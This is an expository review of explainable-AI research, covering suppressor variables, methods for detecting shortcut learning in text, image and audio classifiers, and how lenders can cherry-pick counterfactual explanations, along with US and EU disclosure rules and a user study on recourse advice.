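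In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out how large such a score can be. In their model, the first feature is the label, coded as −1 or 1, plus noise. The second feature is noise alone, so by itself it predicts the label no better than chance. If the noise is the same in both, subtracting the second feature from the first leaves exactly the label, and the two features get weights of 1 and −1.

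More generally, if the noise in the two features has correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best linear classifier gives the second feature −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the first. With *c* = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this ratio is about −1.01, so the feature unrelated to the label gets a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the feature that carries all the information about the label.

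They prove that many popular methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and common versions of Shapley values, give suppressors nonzero scores. One exception scores each feature by how closely it varies with the model's output across the data. In the blood-pressure example, age would score 0, because patients of every age are equally likely to be above normal. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found in experiments that many methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

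Whether a nonzero score for age is an error depends on what the score is for. Haufe and colleagues want a feature to count as important only if it is associated with the label, because otherwise experts can't use the scores to check a model or discover causes of disease. But a score of 0 for age would mislead someone who wants to know what the model's output depends on. Their objection applies most strongly to people who treat a score that describes the model as evidence about the disease.

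Suppressors also complicate the husky example. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. A network could use the brightness of snow to correct its estimate of an animal's colour, and a heatmap might then highlight the snow even though the network wasn't using it as a shortcut. Distinguishing a suppressor from a shortcut would require checking whether snow is correlated with one of the labels in the training data.

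### Removing a cue from a text

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both this test and the search for features to test in text classifiers. Its main experiments use networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for examples containing "never" as for the others, but a network trained on the data may not use the word.

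UNMASK first gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns. The language model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK then keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

It then screens the patterns on examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label, such as sentences that contain "never" without contradicting anything. If the network outputs "contradiction" more often for these examples than for texts without the cue, the pattern goes on to the next stage.

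In UNMASK, a second language model removes the cue and tries to keep the relation between the sentences. For example, if the first sentence is "The shop opens every day" and the second is "The shop never opens on Sundays", the second could become "The shop is closed on Sundays", which still contradicts the first. The code for the pattern confirms that "never" is gone, and a third language model checks the meaning. Rejected edits go back for another attempt. UNMASK counts the cue as a cause of the output if removing it lowers the probability of "contradiction" by a clear margin across many examples.

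From this dataset the program selected ten cues, mostly involving overlapping words, negation or sentence length. The editing test confirmed nine of them for a network called BERT and six for the newer RoBERTa. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, had an especially strong association with "contradiction" (odds ratio 10.01), but neither network relied on it enough for the cue to pass the test. A strong pattern in the training data therefore does not necessarily become a shortcut in the network.

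Some independent evidence supports the cues that passed. Retraining BERT to rely less on them raised its accuracy by 12.58 percentage points, to about 65%, on a separate test designed to detect networks that judge by overlapping words.

The edits are less precise than changing one entry on a loan form. The new sentence about the shop drops the word "opens", which it shared with the first sentence, and adds "closed". If the output changes, either change may be part of the reason. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of the text fixed. When they checked 100 accepted edits, the correct label had stayed the same in 94, so a few edits had also changed the meaning.

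When a text contains several of the cues under test, UNMASK normally removes them together. This avoids missing cues that are each sufficient on their own, but it measures only their combined effect. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten selected cues passed when the program removed them jointly. When it removed one cue and preserved the others, one of the ten failed for BERT. That cue may affect the prediction only when the others are absent, or it may have no effect and have passed only because the others were removed too.

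On film reviews, the program found words that strongly predicted whether a review was positive, but none of the 13 it could test passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. The result doesn't show that the classifier ignores them. An edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive will probably leave or add other words of praise, and any of these may be enough for the classifier to label it positive.

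The method also can't find a shortcut unless someone can write it as a simple test on the text. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the shortcuts it would miss.

### Changing a picture

Pictures are harder to edit in this way. Removing the snow behind a husky also changes the brightness of the scene, the light reflected onto the fur and the outline of the legs. A generative model, which learns from many images to produce new ones, usually also learns which things occur together. If most of the wolves it learned from stood on snow, it might make the animal look more like a dog when it replaces the snow with grass. The label could then change because the animal looks different, and the user would wrongly blame the snow. Code can easily check that "never" was removed from a sentence, but there is no equally simple way to check that only the snow was removed from a photograph.

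Many tools search for the smallest change that gives the picture another label, instead of editing a named feature. That change can leave a spurious feature untouched. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points for snow and 2 for a long muzzle, and outputs "wolf" for 4 or more. A long-muzzled wolf on snow gets 5 points, and removing either feature changes the label to "husky". If the snow covers 40% of the photograph and the muzzle 2%, a tool that measures change in pixels will shorten the muzzle. The user sees a wolf turn into a husky with a shorter face and may think that the classifier has learned something sensible about wolves. A tool that counted altered features would treat the two changes as equally small.

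Counterfactual pictures can still help repair a classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares several ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on spurious features. One of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds counterfactual images to the training data. Suppose adding snow to a picture of a husky makes the classifier output "wolf". The picture still shows a husky, so training on it with the label "husky" weakens the classifier's link between snow and wolves.

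Delzer and Bender made the task realistic by using few training images and very strong spurious correlations. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the rest, and counterfactual knowledge distillation improved the classifiers most consistently. Unlike the other methods they compared, it also needs no labels for which images contain the spurious feature. But choosing among the corrected classifiers was unreliable, because the images set aside for that purpose contained the same correlation with very few exceptions, so a classifier that still used the spurious feature could score well on them.

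### Looking for patterns across a whole dataset

An explanation of one image may highlight an odd detail without showing that the detail recurs in other images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore groups the heatmaps of many images by similarity, and a person then inspects the groups. In a well-known case, a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. A person would easily notice a group of "horse" heatmaps that all highlight the same corner.

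Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find which images contained the spurious feature, and report that it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. Imbalance is a problem because when a spurious feature strongly predicts the label, few images have one without the other, and a correction method needs those images most. SpRAy also works by grouping ordinary heatmaps, so it can't find a cue that none of them shows.

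*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies a similar idea to sound, but adds descriptions in words. Its program masks short segments of a recording to find the ones that most affect the label. Six audio-language models describe those segments, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings with the same label. The program keeps a description if at least three of the six models support it.

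They trained five classifiers on recordings in which one sound usually accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Four learned the shortcut, as shown by a significant drop in performance when the accompanying sound was absent. The program clearly exposed three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speech for running liquid. For birds recorded in wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", which is true but so general that someone would have to listen to the recordings to learn that it was wind. For the fifth classifier, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, it correctly reported nothing about clocks.

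Some of its other descriptions were wrong or puzzling. It reported an "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without laughter, apparently because the audio-language models misidentified the clapping. A reader who didn't know which shortcuts to expect would have to sort such errors from real findings.

Words help less when people can't perceive the feature. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, for instance, but clinicians generally can't reliably. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) presents a method called OSCAR for such cases. To test whether a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease uses signs of sex as a shortcut, OSCAR compares it with two other networks. One predicts sex from the same kind of scan. The other is a reference network that also diagnoses the disease but was trained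 on data in which similar proportions of men and women have it.

For each network, OSCAR divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in every scan and takes each region's median rank. It then adjusts the other two networks' rankings by subtracting what the reference network's ranking predicts, and correlates the remainders. A high correlation means that the important regions for the diagnostic and sex networks overlap more than the diagnosis alone would explain. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations changed with how strongly sex was associated with the label in the training data.

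This is evidence of a shortcut, but two networks can use the same region for different reasons. The result also covers the whole dataset at once, so it can miss a shortcut that occurs in only some images. If a region is the most important one in 40% of the scans and unimportant in the rest, its median rank will be low.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) deal with this by making the comparison for each image and then grouping images with similar results. Across five image datasets, they found that one dataset could contain several such groups, with different patterns and error rates. An auditor can then start with the groups where the classifier makes the most mistakes.

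Their maps need careful reading because a region can count towards the shortcut whether both networks give it more importance than expected or both give it less. The method also requires someone to name the attribute in advance and supply its value for the training images. An auditor who suspected that a classifier relied on sex could test for it, but the method would not reveal reliance on a hospital tag that the auditor had never considered, because there would be no second network to compare.

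## The refusal letter that gives one true reason among several

An auditor of a classifier can choose which attribute to test, but a loan applicant usually sees only the reasons the lender sends her. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a fictional lender, Bob, whose model considers income, gender and years worked. The model rejects Alice, who asks for an explanation. Bob generates several counterfactuals and sends her one: the model would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. Alice gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan.

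Bob had also found that the model would have accepted her if she had identified as male. He left this out so that she wouldn't learn that the decision depended on gender.

As in Asher and colleagues' example, both counterfactuals are true. A change of gender alone would have reversed the refusal, so every set of features sufficient for the refusal includes gender, the one feature Bob left out. Yet Alice's later success seems to confirm that he gave her the real reason.

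### How a program finds the closest counterfactual

Bob's letter follows a form that *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes for automated decisions. The first part gives the score and the values of some variables that led to it. The second part gives what the score would have been if those variables had had certain other values and all other variables had stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

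To find the other values, a program solves this problem:

min<sub>*x′*</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> [ λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*) ]

Here *x* is the actual input, *x′* is an altered input, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for it and *y′* is the desired score. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and *d* measures how far *x′* is from *x*. The program searches for an *x′* that makes the sum small, then raises λ to increase the penalty, and repeats until the score is close enough to *y′*. Training a network instead adjusts the weights and keeps the inputs fixed.

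For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x′*<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

MAD<sub>*k*</sub> is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median difference between people's values and the median value. If half of all applicants have incomes within £10,000 of the median, a raise of £5,000 adds 0.5 to the distance. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

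The "closest" counterfactual is therefore closest only according to *d*. The phrase "all other variables constant" applies to *x′*, because the program can change one entry without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that a person who checks her record for mistakes can treat the entries as independent, since a wrong income figure doesn't make her age wrong. They add that an accurate causal model of the features would be very hard to build and to explain to the public.

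To show how much the choice of distance matters, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. For a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the answer with plain squared distance was a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and being white. With the distance above, it was an exam score of 33.5 and being white, with the grade average still at 3.3. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grade averages, so the plain distance treated two extra grade points as a small change, even though the usual maximum is 4.

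The counterfactuals for both black students included a change of race, and those for the three white students did not, although all five came from the same network. If the closest counterfactual changes someone's race, the prediction depended on race, because an unnecessary change would have made the counterfactual more distant. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

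They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals in many cases, since one may concern something the applicant can't change while another gives her something to work on. The program can produce such a set by starting its search from different random points, because it may find a different counterfactual each time. The lender still chooses which ones to show, so even a varied set could leave out gender.

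### What to hold fixed and what to leave alone

Holding everything else constant makes sense when an applicant corrects an entry on a form, but less sense when she earns more money. Sander Beckers illustrates this in *Causal Explanations and XAI* with a bank that approves a loan if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and an initial deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000. Her total is 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

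If her savings stayed at 25,000, she would need an income of just over 100,000. But if her savings rose with her income, an income of just over 85,000 would be enough, because she would then have just over 28,000 in savings.

The second figure is a more realistic target, but an applicant who hears only about income may think her savings don't matter. Suppose her income reaches 86,000, which brings her savings to 28,300 and her total to 227,500. If she then spends 1,000 of her savings, the total falls to 222,500 and the bank refuses her again.

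Beckers therefore adds to a counterfactual explanation which facts it holds at their actual values, here the initial deposit, and which variables nobody may interfere with, here the savings. The two differ because savings left alone can rise with income, whereas holding them at 25,000 would mean intervening to stop that rise. The full explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of just over 85,000, given her initial deposit of 2,500 and provided that her savings grew in the usual way.

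Sufficient sets need the same care. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. Her income and deposit are enough for approval if nobody touches the savings. If she hears that they are enough and spends 20,000 of her savings, her total drops to 150,000, which is too low for approval. Savings of 45,001, by contrast, are enough whatever her income. Beckers proves that these two kinds of sufficiency coincide when no feature affects another.

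The applicant may also change a feature that the explanation left out. Barocas and colleagues discuss a lender whose model counts both income and length of employment. If the lender tells an applicant only to raise her income, she may take a better-paid job. Her length of employment then resets to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she had waited for a raise in her old job, both features would have improved, and she would have needed a smaller raise than the explanation suggested.

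What an explanation holds fixed can also determine whether it reveals discrimination. In another of Beckers's examples, a company hires a candidate unless Billy or Cindy rejects him. Billy rejects every religious candidate, and Cindy rejects everyone else. The company could truthfully tell a religious candidate that it would have turned him down even if he weren't religious. Yet Billy rejected him for being religious. If we hold fixed that Cindy didn't reject him, he would have got the job without his religion. No counterfactual that changes only the candidate's own data would reveal this.

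Beckers assumes complete knowledge of how the features affect one another. A bank rarely knows how a raise would affect an applicant's savings, but it knows which entries its program left unchanged, and it could list them in the letter.

### Two ways to rank five candidates

A lender that wants to hide a feature may not need to break any rule, because it can choose the rule afterwards. Hinns and colleagues give an example with a 30-year-old woman who has an income of €25,000 and a temporary contract. The model refuses her, and the lender finds five changes that would each have led to approval. The last two columns rank them in different ways:

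| Candidate | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e*₁ | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| *e*₂ | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| *e*₃ | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| *e*₄ | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| *e*₅ | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

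To compute the distance, they rescale income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five candidates is 0 and the highest is 1. A change of gender or contract counts as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which gives √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044 for *e*₁ and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025 for *e*₃.

If the lender counts changed features, *e*₁ comes first and the applicant learns that gender mattered. If it uses the scaled distance, *e*₃ comes first, and she hears only about €1,000 more income, a permanent contract and being a year older. A lender could look at all five, decide to hide gender, and then announce that it always uses the distance. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. (They write at one point that the lender avoids changing gender by choosing *e*₄, but *e*₄ does change it. Only *e*₂ and *e*₃ leave it alone.)

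The distance ranking also depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the scaled changes without squaring them, *e*₁ and *e*₃ tie at 1.3. If we keep the squares but rescale over incomes that span €200,000 and ages that span 50 years, *e*₁ comes first again. These are all reasonable choices, and an applicant can't know which one the lender made, or when. Real lenders could differ in the same way. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's.

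Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not come first in the ranking that the lender is supposed to use. In the opening story, Bob claimed to prefer explanations that change fewer features. He broke his own rule by sending an explanation that changes two features when the one about gender changes only one.

But this definition works only if the rule is sound. If Bob had decided from the start never to mention gender, his letter would have come first in his ranking. Hinns and colleagues assume that the rule is sound and fixed in advance, and they leave it to each field to decide what counts as sound. That decision is hard here because a ban on features people can't easily change keeps advice practical, since telling Alice to become male would be useless, but the same ban can also hide discrimination, whatever the lender's motives.

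### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then asked whether an outside auditor could catch a lender like Bob. They used Adult, a standard set of census records; a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote); and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. In the mode they mostly used, DiCE replaces one of a person's features with a value from another record and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, DiCE changes more features at once and stops as soon as the output changes. The result depends on the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices.

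They considered three levels of access. With full access, the auditor gets the model, the code, the seeds and the rule that Bob claims to use. Bob ran DiCE with ten seeds and claimed to report the closest result for each person, but he secretly avoided any result that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor repeated the procedure for ten people and caught him, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest.

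Bob did better when he claimed to report the explanation that changed the fewest features. For the first ten people, his explanations changed no more features than the best available ones, so the auditor found nothing wrong. Among the first 100 people, eight of his explanations changed more features than necessary. Even an auditor who checks thousands of people can compare the explanations only with the procedure Bob discloses. If he tried several other programs first and never mentioned them, rerunning the disclosed one would still reproduce his letters exactly.

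With partial access, some information is missing, such as the seeds. To test how much this matters, Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and DiCE's seed 50 times, each time running DiCE once with all features available and once with the sensitive ones banned. All 200 runs used the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run's explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted run's. Restricting the search can steer DiCE away from pointless changes, so explanations can look better when the sensitive features are banned. Results differed even more between versions of DiCE than between seeds.

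These tests measure the quality of the explanations, not their content. An auditor with 500 explanations from a restricted run could notice that none of them changes anyone's sex. That wouldn't prove dishonesty, since Bob could reply that he gives only advice people can follow. But an auditor who can query the model doesn't need to catch Bob cherry-picking, because she can change only the sex in each record and count how often the output changes. This would miss people the model would have refused anyway on other grounds, but it could still show that the model uses sex.

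At the third level, people have only the explanations, as when rejected applicants compare their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is then undetectable if the lender could have used any model and any method, because nobody can rule out that a better explanation existed. Applicants can check more if the lender has claimed to use a simple model. A linear model, for example, adds up weighted features, so a higher income must push every applicant's score in the same direction. If some applicants read that they needed a higher income and others that they needed a lower one, the lender's claim to use a linear model is false. The letters still don't reveal which reasons the lender withheld.

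Because detection is hard, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the lender's choices in advance. Regulators and industries could agree on standard methods and rankings, and lenders could declare their random seeds before seeing results.

### Advice, reasons and grounds for complaint

Choosing a ranking in advance requires deciding what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. Later writers argue that one counterfactual often can't do all three.

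Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, discuss a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank would have approved it if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Suppose that age weighed most in the decision and that the change in age was also the closest counterfactual. The counterfactual about debt and income provides recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a better decision next time, but it hides the main reason and makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility.

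They compare this with a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke fire regulations. When the tenants ask why the fire spread, he could say it wouldn't have spread if they had removed their furniture and books from the walls and installed fountains. That may be true, and the tenants could follow the advice in their next home, but it is an absurd answer from the person who broke the regulations.

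Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also describe what they call explanation hacking. A complex model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, and a company can search them for one that suits its purposes. They liken this to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. Neither practice requires an intention to deceive. A company could conceal bias simply by looking for explanations that its customers find helpful. Explanation hacking is broader than cherry-picking as Hinns and colleagues define it, since the company may follow its stated rule throughout.

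Barocas and colleagues see the same problem in the power to choose what to disclose. A lender decides both whether to make a loan and at what interest rate, so it has to choose which outcome its counterfactual leads to. It could choose the rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn what would have got her a cheaper loan. To tailor its advice to her interests instead, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, which would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and propose exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

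Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would prioritize explanations that help people understand the main reasons for a decision, which would have exposed the role of age in their example. But they leave open how to separate main reasons from minor ones. One of their suggestions is to use closeness to the point where the output changes, but this depends on the distance measure chosen, as the five candidates show. Another is to look for features that matter across many people, but this could miss a feature that decided only a few cases.

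Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that the main reason isn't always the one an applicant needs. Their example is Kenji, whom a company rejects for a job. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white, though by the company's measure this is a larger change. Huang and Grote hold that Kenji should be able to challenge the decision on the ground of race, even if race was not the primary reason and the counterfactual about it was not minimal.

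Contestability here means giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. A counterfactual meets this standard if it changes a feature that the company was not allowed to use and the decision's dependence on that feature is robust.

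One counterfactual can rarely provide both recourse and grounds for a complaint, because recourse depends on features that people can change, while complaints about discrimination usually concern features that they can't easily change, such as race or age. Bob's letter gave Alice good advice, which she used successfully, but no grounds for contesting the original decision.

Even a letter that covers each protected feature separately can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote consider an applicant who would not have got an interview if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have if she had been a white man. To rule out such cases, a company has to test combinations of features. Five yes-or-no protected features give 31 combinations, and each additional feature roughly doubles the number.

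### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test several counterfactuals of their own on the model. An applicant who suspects racial bias could change the race entered for her and see whether the decision changes, without relying on the company to choose that counterfactual. Applicants could also draw on facts that only they know. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination complaint after employers used personality tests to screen job applicants. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition did not affect his work. Someone in his position could ask whether a better test result would have got him an interview, then use such reports to argue that the test was irrelevant.

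Several queries can reveal a reason for refusal that a single query would miss. Suppose either an applicant's short contract or her ethnicity would be enough for a bank to refuse her. She can discover the second ground by comparing the result of changing only her contract with the result of changing both.

The applicant still has to think of the right questions. Huang and Grote compare her with a patient who knows everything about his own life but not which part explains his headaches. They recommend giving applicants access to case workers, who would know the law, the model and earlier complaints. They also suggest a summary of the features that most affect the model's decisions on average, although an average could hide a feature that matters only in combination with others.

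The proposal creates a privacy risk, because someone who can query a model often enough may be able to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information. Reconstructing a real model takes many queries, but applicants can pool their results. Privacy protections work only if they limit the number of queries, and Huang and Grote accept that a stricter limit makes an applicant less likely to find what she needs. They suggest setting the limit according to what is at stake. Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies worried about trade secrets, or about people gaming the model, would allow much exploration.

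Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she would see that she already met it and notice the mistake. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable than giving her any number of counterfactuals.

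### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interprets it as requiring the principal reasons but no specific number, and has discouraged lists of more than four. Barocas and colleagues quote the rule that a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is stricter than requiring one true reason, but it does not require every reason. Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "principal".

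The official commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. For the first loan applicant, either method identifies both the short contract and the paper form, whereas a counterfactual would include only one.

She still would not learn that changing either one would have been enough. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. But citing internal standards or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough.

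A 2023 CFPB circular stated that lenders using AI could not rely on the bureau's sample checklist of reasons if those reasons did not accurately identify the principal ones. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists this circular among the guidance the bureau withdrew in May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also includes a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms. Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal the regulation, so lenders must still give the principal reasons.

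The CFPB's (2026) amendments to Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, affect what applicants can do with those reasons. They cover disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs, but not the reasons in refusal notices. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the new rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others. Evidence that a lender used a protected feature itself, such as the counterfactual Bob withheld, therefore matters more to someone relying on the regulation.

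Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice took a different view in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which concerned a customer who was refused a contract by a mobile phone company after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in such cases to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

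The Court ruled that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be sufficient. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not specify how many changes a company must describe or who chooses them. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

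So neither the American nor the European rule requires a company to give all the reasons for a decision. Bob's letter would still be hard to defend under either. If gender was a principal reason, Regulation B would have required him to disclose it. The letter did tell Alice how different data would have changed the result, but under the GDPR the Court also expects people to be able to understand which of their personal data a company used and how. Alice could not have learned from the letter that the model used her gender.

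## The internship experiment: what people conclude from one explanation

If a refusal letter gives one correct way to reverse the decision, its reader may follow it without looking for a quicker one. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three online experiments designed to create this situation.

Participants played career counsellors advising students whose internship applications had failed. They saw a student's résumé, which rated four skills from zero to five stars, and feedback from the hiring manager explaining the rejection. They then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star to one skill. The plan had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out. A successful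 plan earned the participant a bonus of 10 cents if it took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three.

A formula multiplied each student's four ratings by 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and added the results, and students got in if the total was high enough. Participants never saw the formula. For each student, seven combinations of courses would have been enough to get in.

In the first experiment, the explanation was either a counterfactual or a list of reason codes. The counterfactual showed the most similar résumé that the formula would have accepted. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, much like the principal reasons in an American refusal letter. They did not include how many stars the student needed.

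### A timetable the explanation didn't take into account

Neither the formula nor the explanations used the timetable. In the "aligned" condition, the student could finish the counterfactual's courses, or those in any of the other six combinations, in two semesters. In the "misaligned" condition, the counterfactual's courses took three semesters, and only one of the seven combinations took two. The most important skill in the reason codes also had no course in the first semester, so participants who saw reason codes faced an obstacle too.

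Suppose a student needs 1.8 more points and each skill has at most one course per semester. Two courses in the most important skill and one in the third most important add 1.9 points. But if courses in the most important skill are offered only in the second and third semesters, this plan takes three semesters. One course in the most important skill and two in the second most important add exactly 1.8 points, and the student may be able to finish them in two semesters.

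Each participant did three tasks for every combination of explanation and timetable. The table leaves out people who failed an attention check. In each pair of figures, the second is for reason codes:

| Experiment | People | Compared with reason codes | Plans accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
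| 2 | 100 | Feature attributions | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| 3 | 102 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

The semester averages cover only successful plans, all of which took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that roughly nine in ten took three. With reason codes, only about half did. In the first experiment, the counterfactual did not significantly increase the number of students accepted. It led to significantly slower plans when the timetable was misaligned and slightly but significantly faster ones when it was aligned.

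The attributions in the second experiment added bars showing how much each skill counted. They made no significant difference to acceptance, and the misaligned plans took slightly longer than with reason codes. Some participants' comments suggest why. One chose two astronomy courses because the skill was "almost double the importance of the others".

In the third experiment, participants got significantly more students accepted with two counterfactuals than with reason codes. The experiment also included a "semi-aligned" timetable, in which one suggested route took two semesters and the other three. Participants mostly chose the faster route, and their plans averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. But when both suggested routes were slow, only about one in twenty successful plans was fast.

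About three quarters of the participants in each experiment preferred the other explanation to reason codes. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. They had 127 volunteers learn to predict whether an app would rate someone as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Volunteers predicted better with counterfactuals than with no explanation. One such counterfactual was that a driver over the limit would have been under it at a higher body weight. Counterfactuals improved predictions no more than statements that a person was over the limit "because" of one feature, yet people found counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more.

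### Did the counsellors think other routes were closed?

Upadhyay and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they believed other routes existed. The participants' free-text comments were mixed. In the third experiment, one participant wrote that "no matter what Harper would be risking coming close to being evicted", although a two-semester route was available. In the first experiment, a participant who preferred reason codes wrote that a counterfactual left open "other paths that could lead to acceptance".

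Participants may also have suspected that there were faster routes but preferred a guaranteed one. Following a slow counterfactual guaranteed a bonus of 1 cent, while a two-semester plan paid 5 cents if it worked. The faster plan therefore had the higher expected bonus if its chance of working was more than one in five. But someone who took the story seriously might have thought a second rejection worse than a delay.

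Reason codes also help a counsellor find another route, because they show which skill to turn to when the most important one isn't available. A single counterfactual doesn't show this, so even someone who was sure that other routes existed would have had to guess what they were.

The third experiment makes it harder to explain the results entirely by a belief that there was only one route. Participants who saw two counterfactuals could tell that neither was the only way to get the internship, yet they kept to the suggested routes at least as closely as participants who saw one. They may have assumed there were no other routes, or they may have trusted the plans they knew would work.

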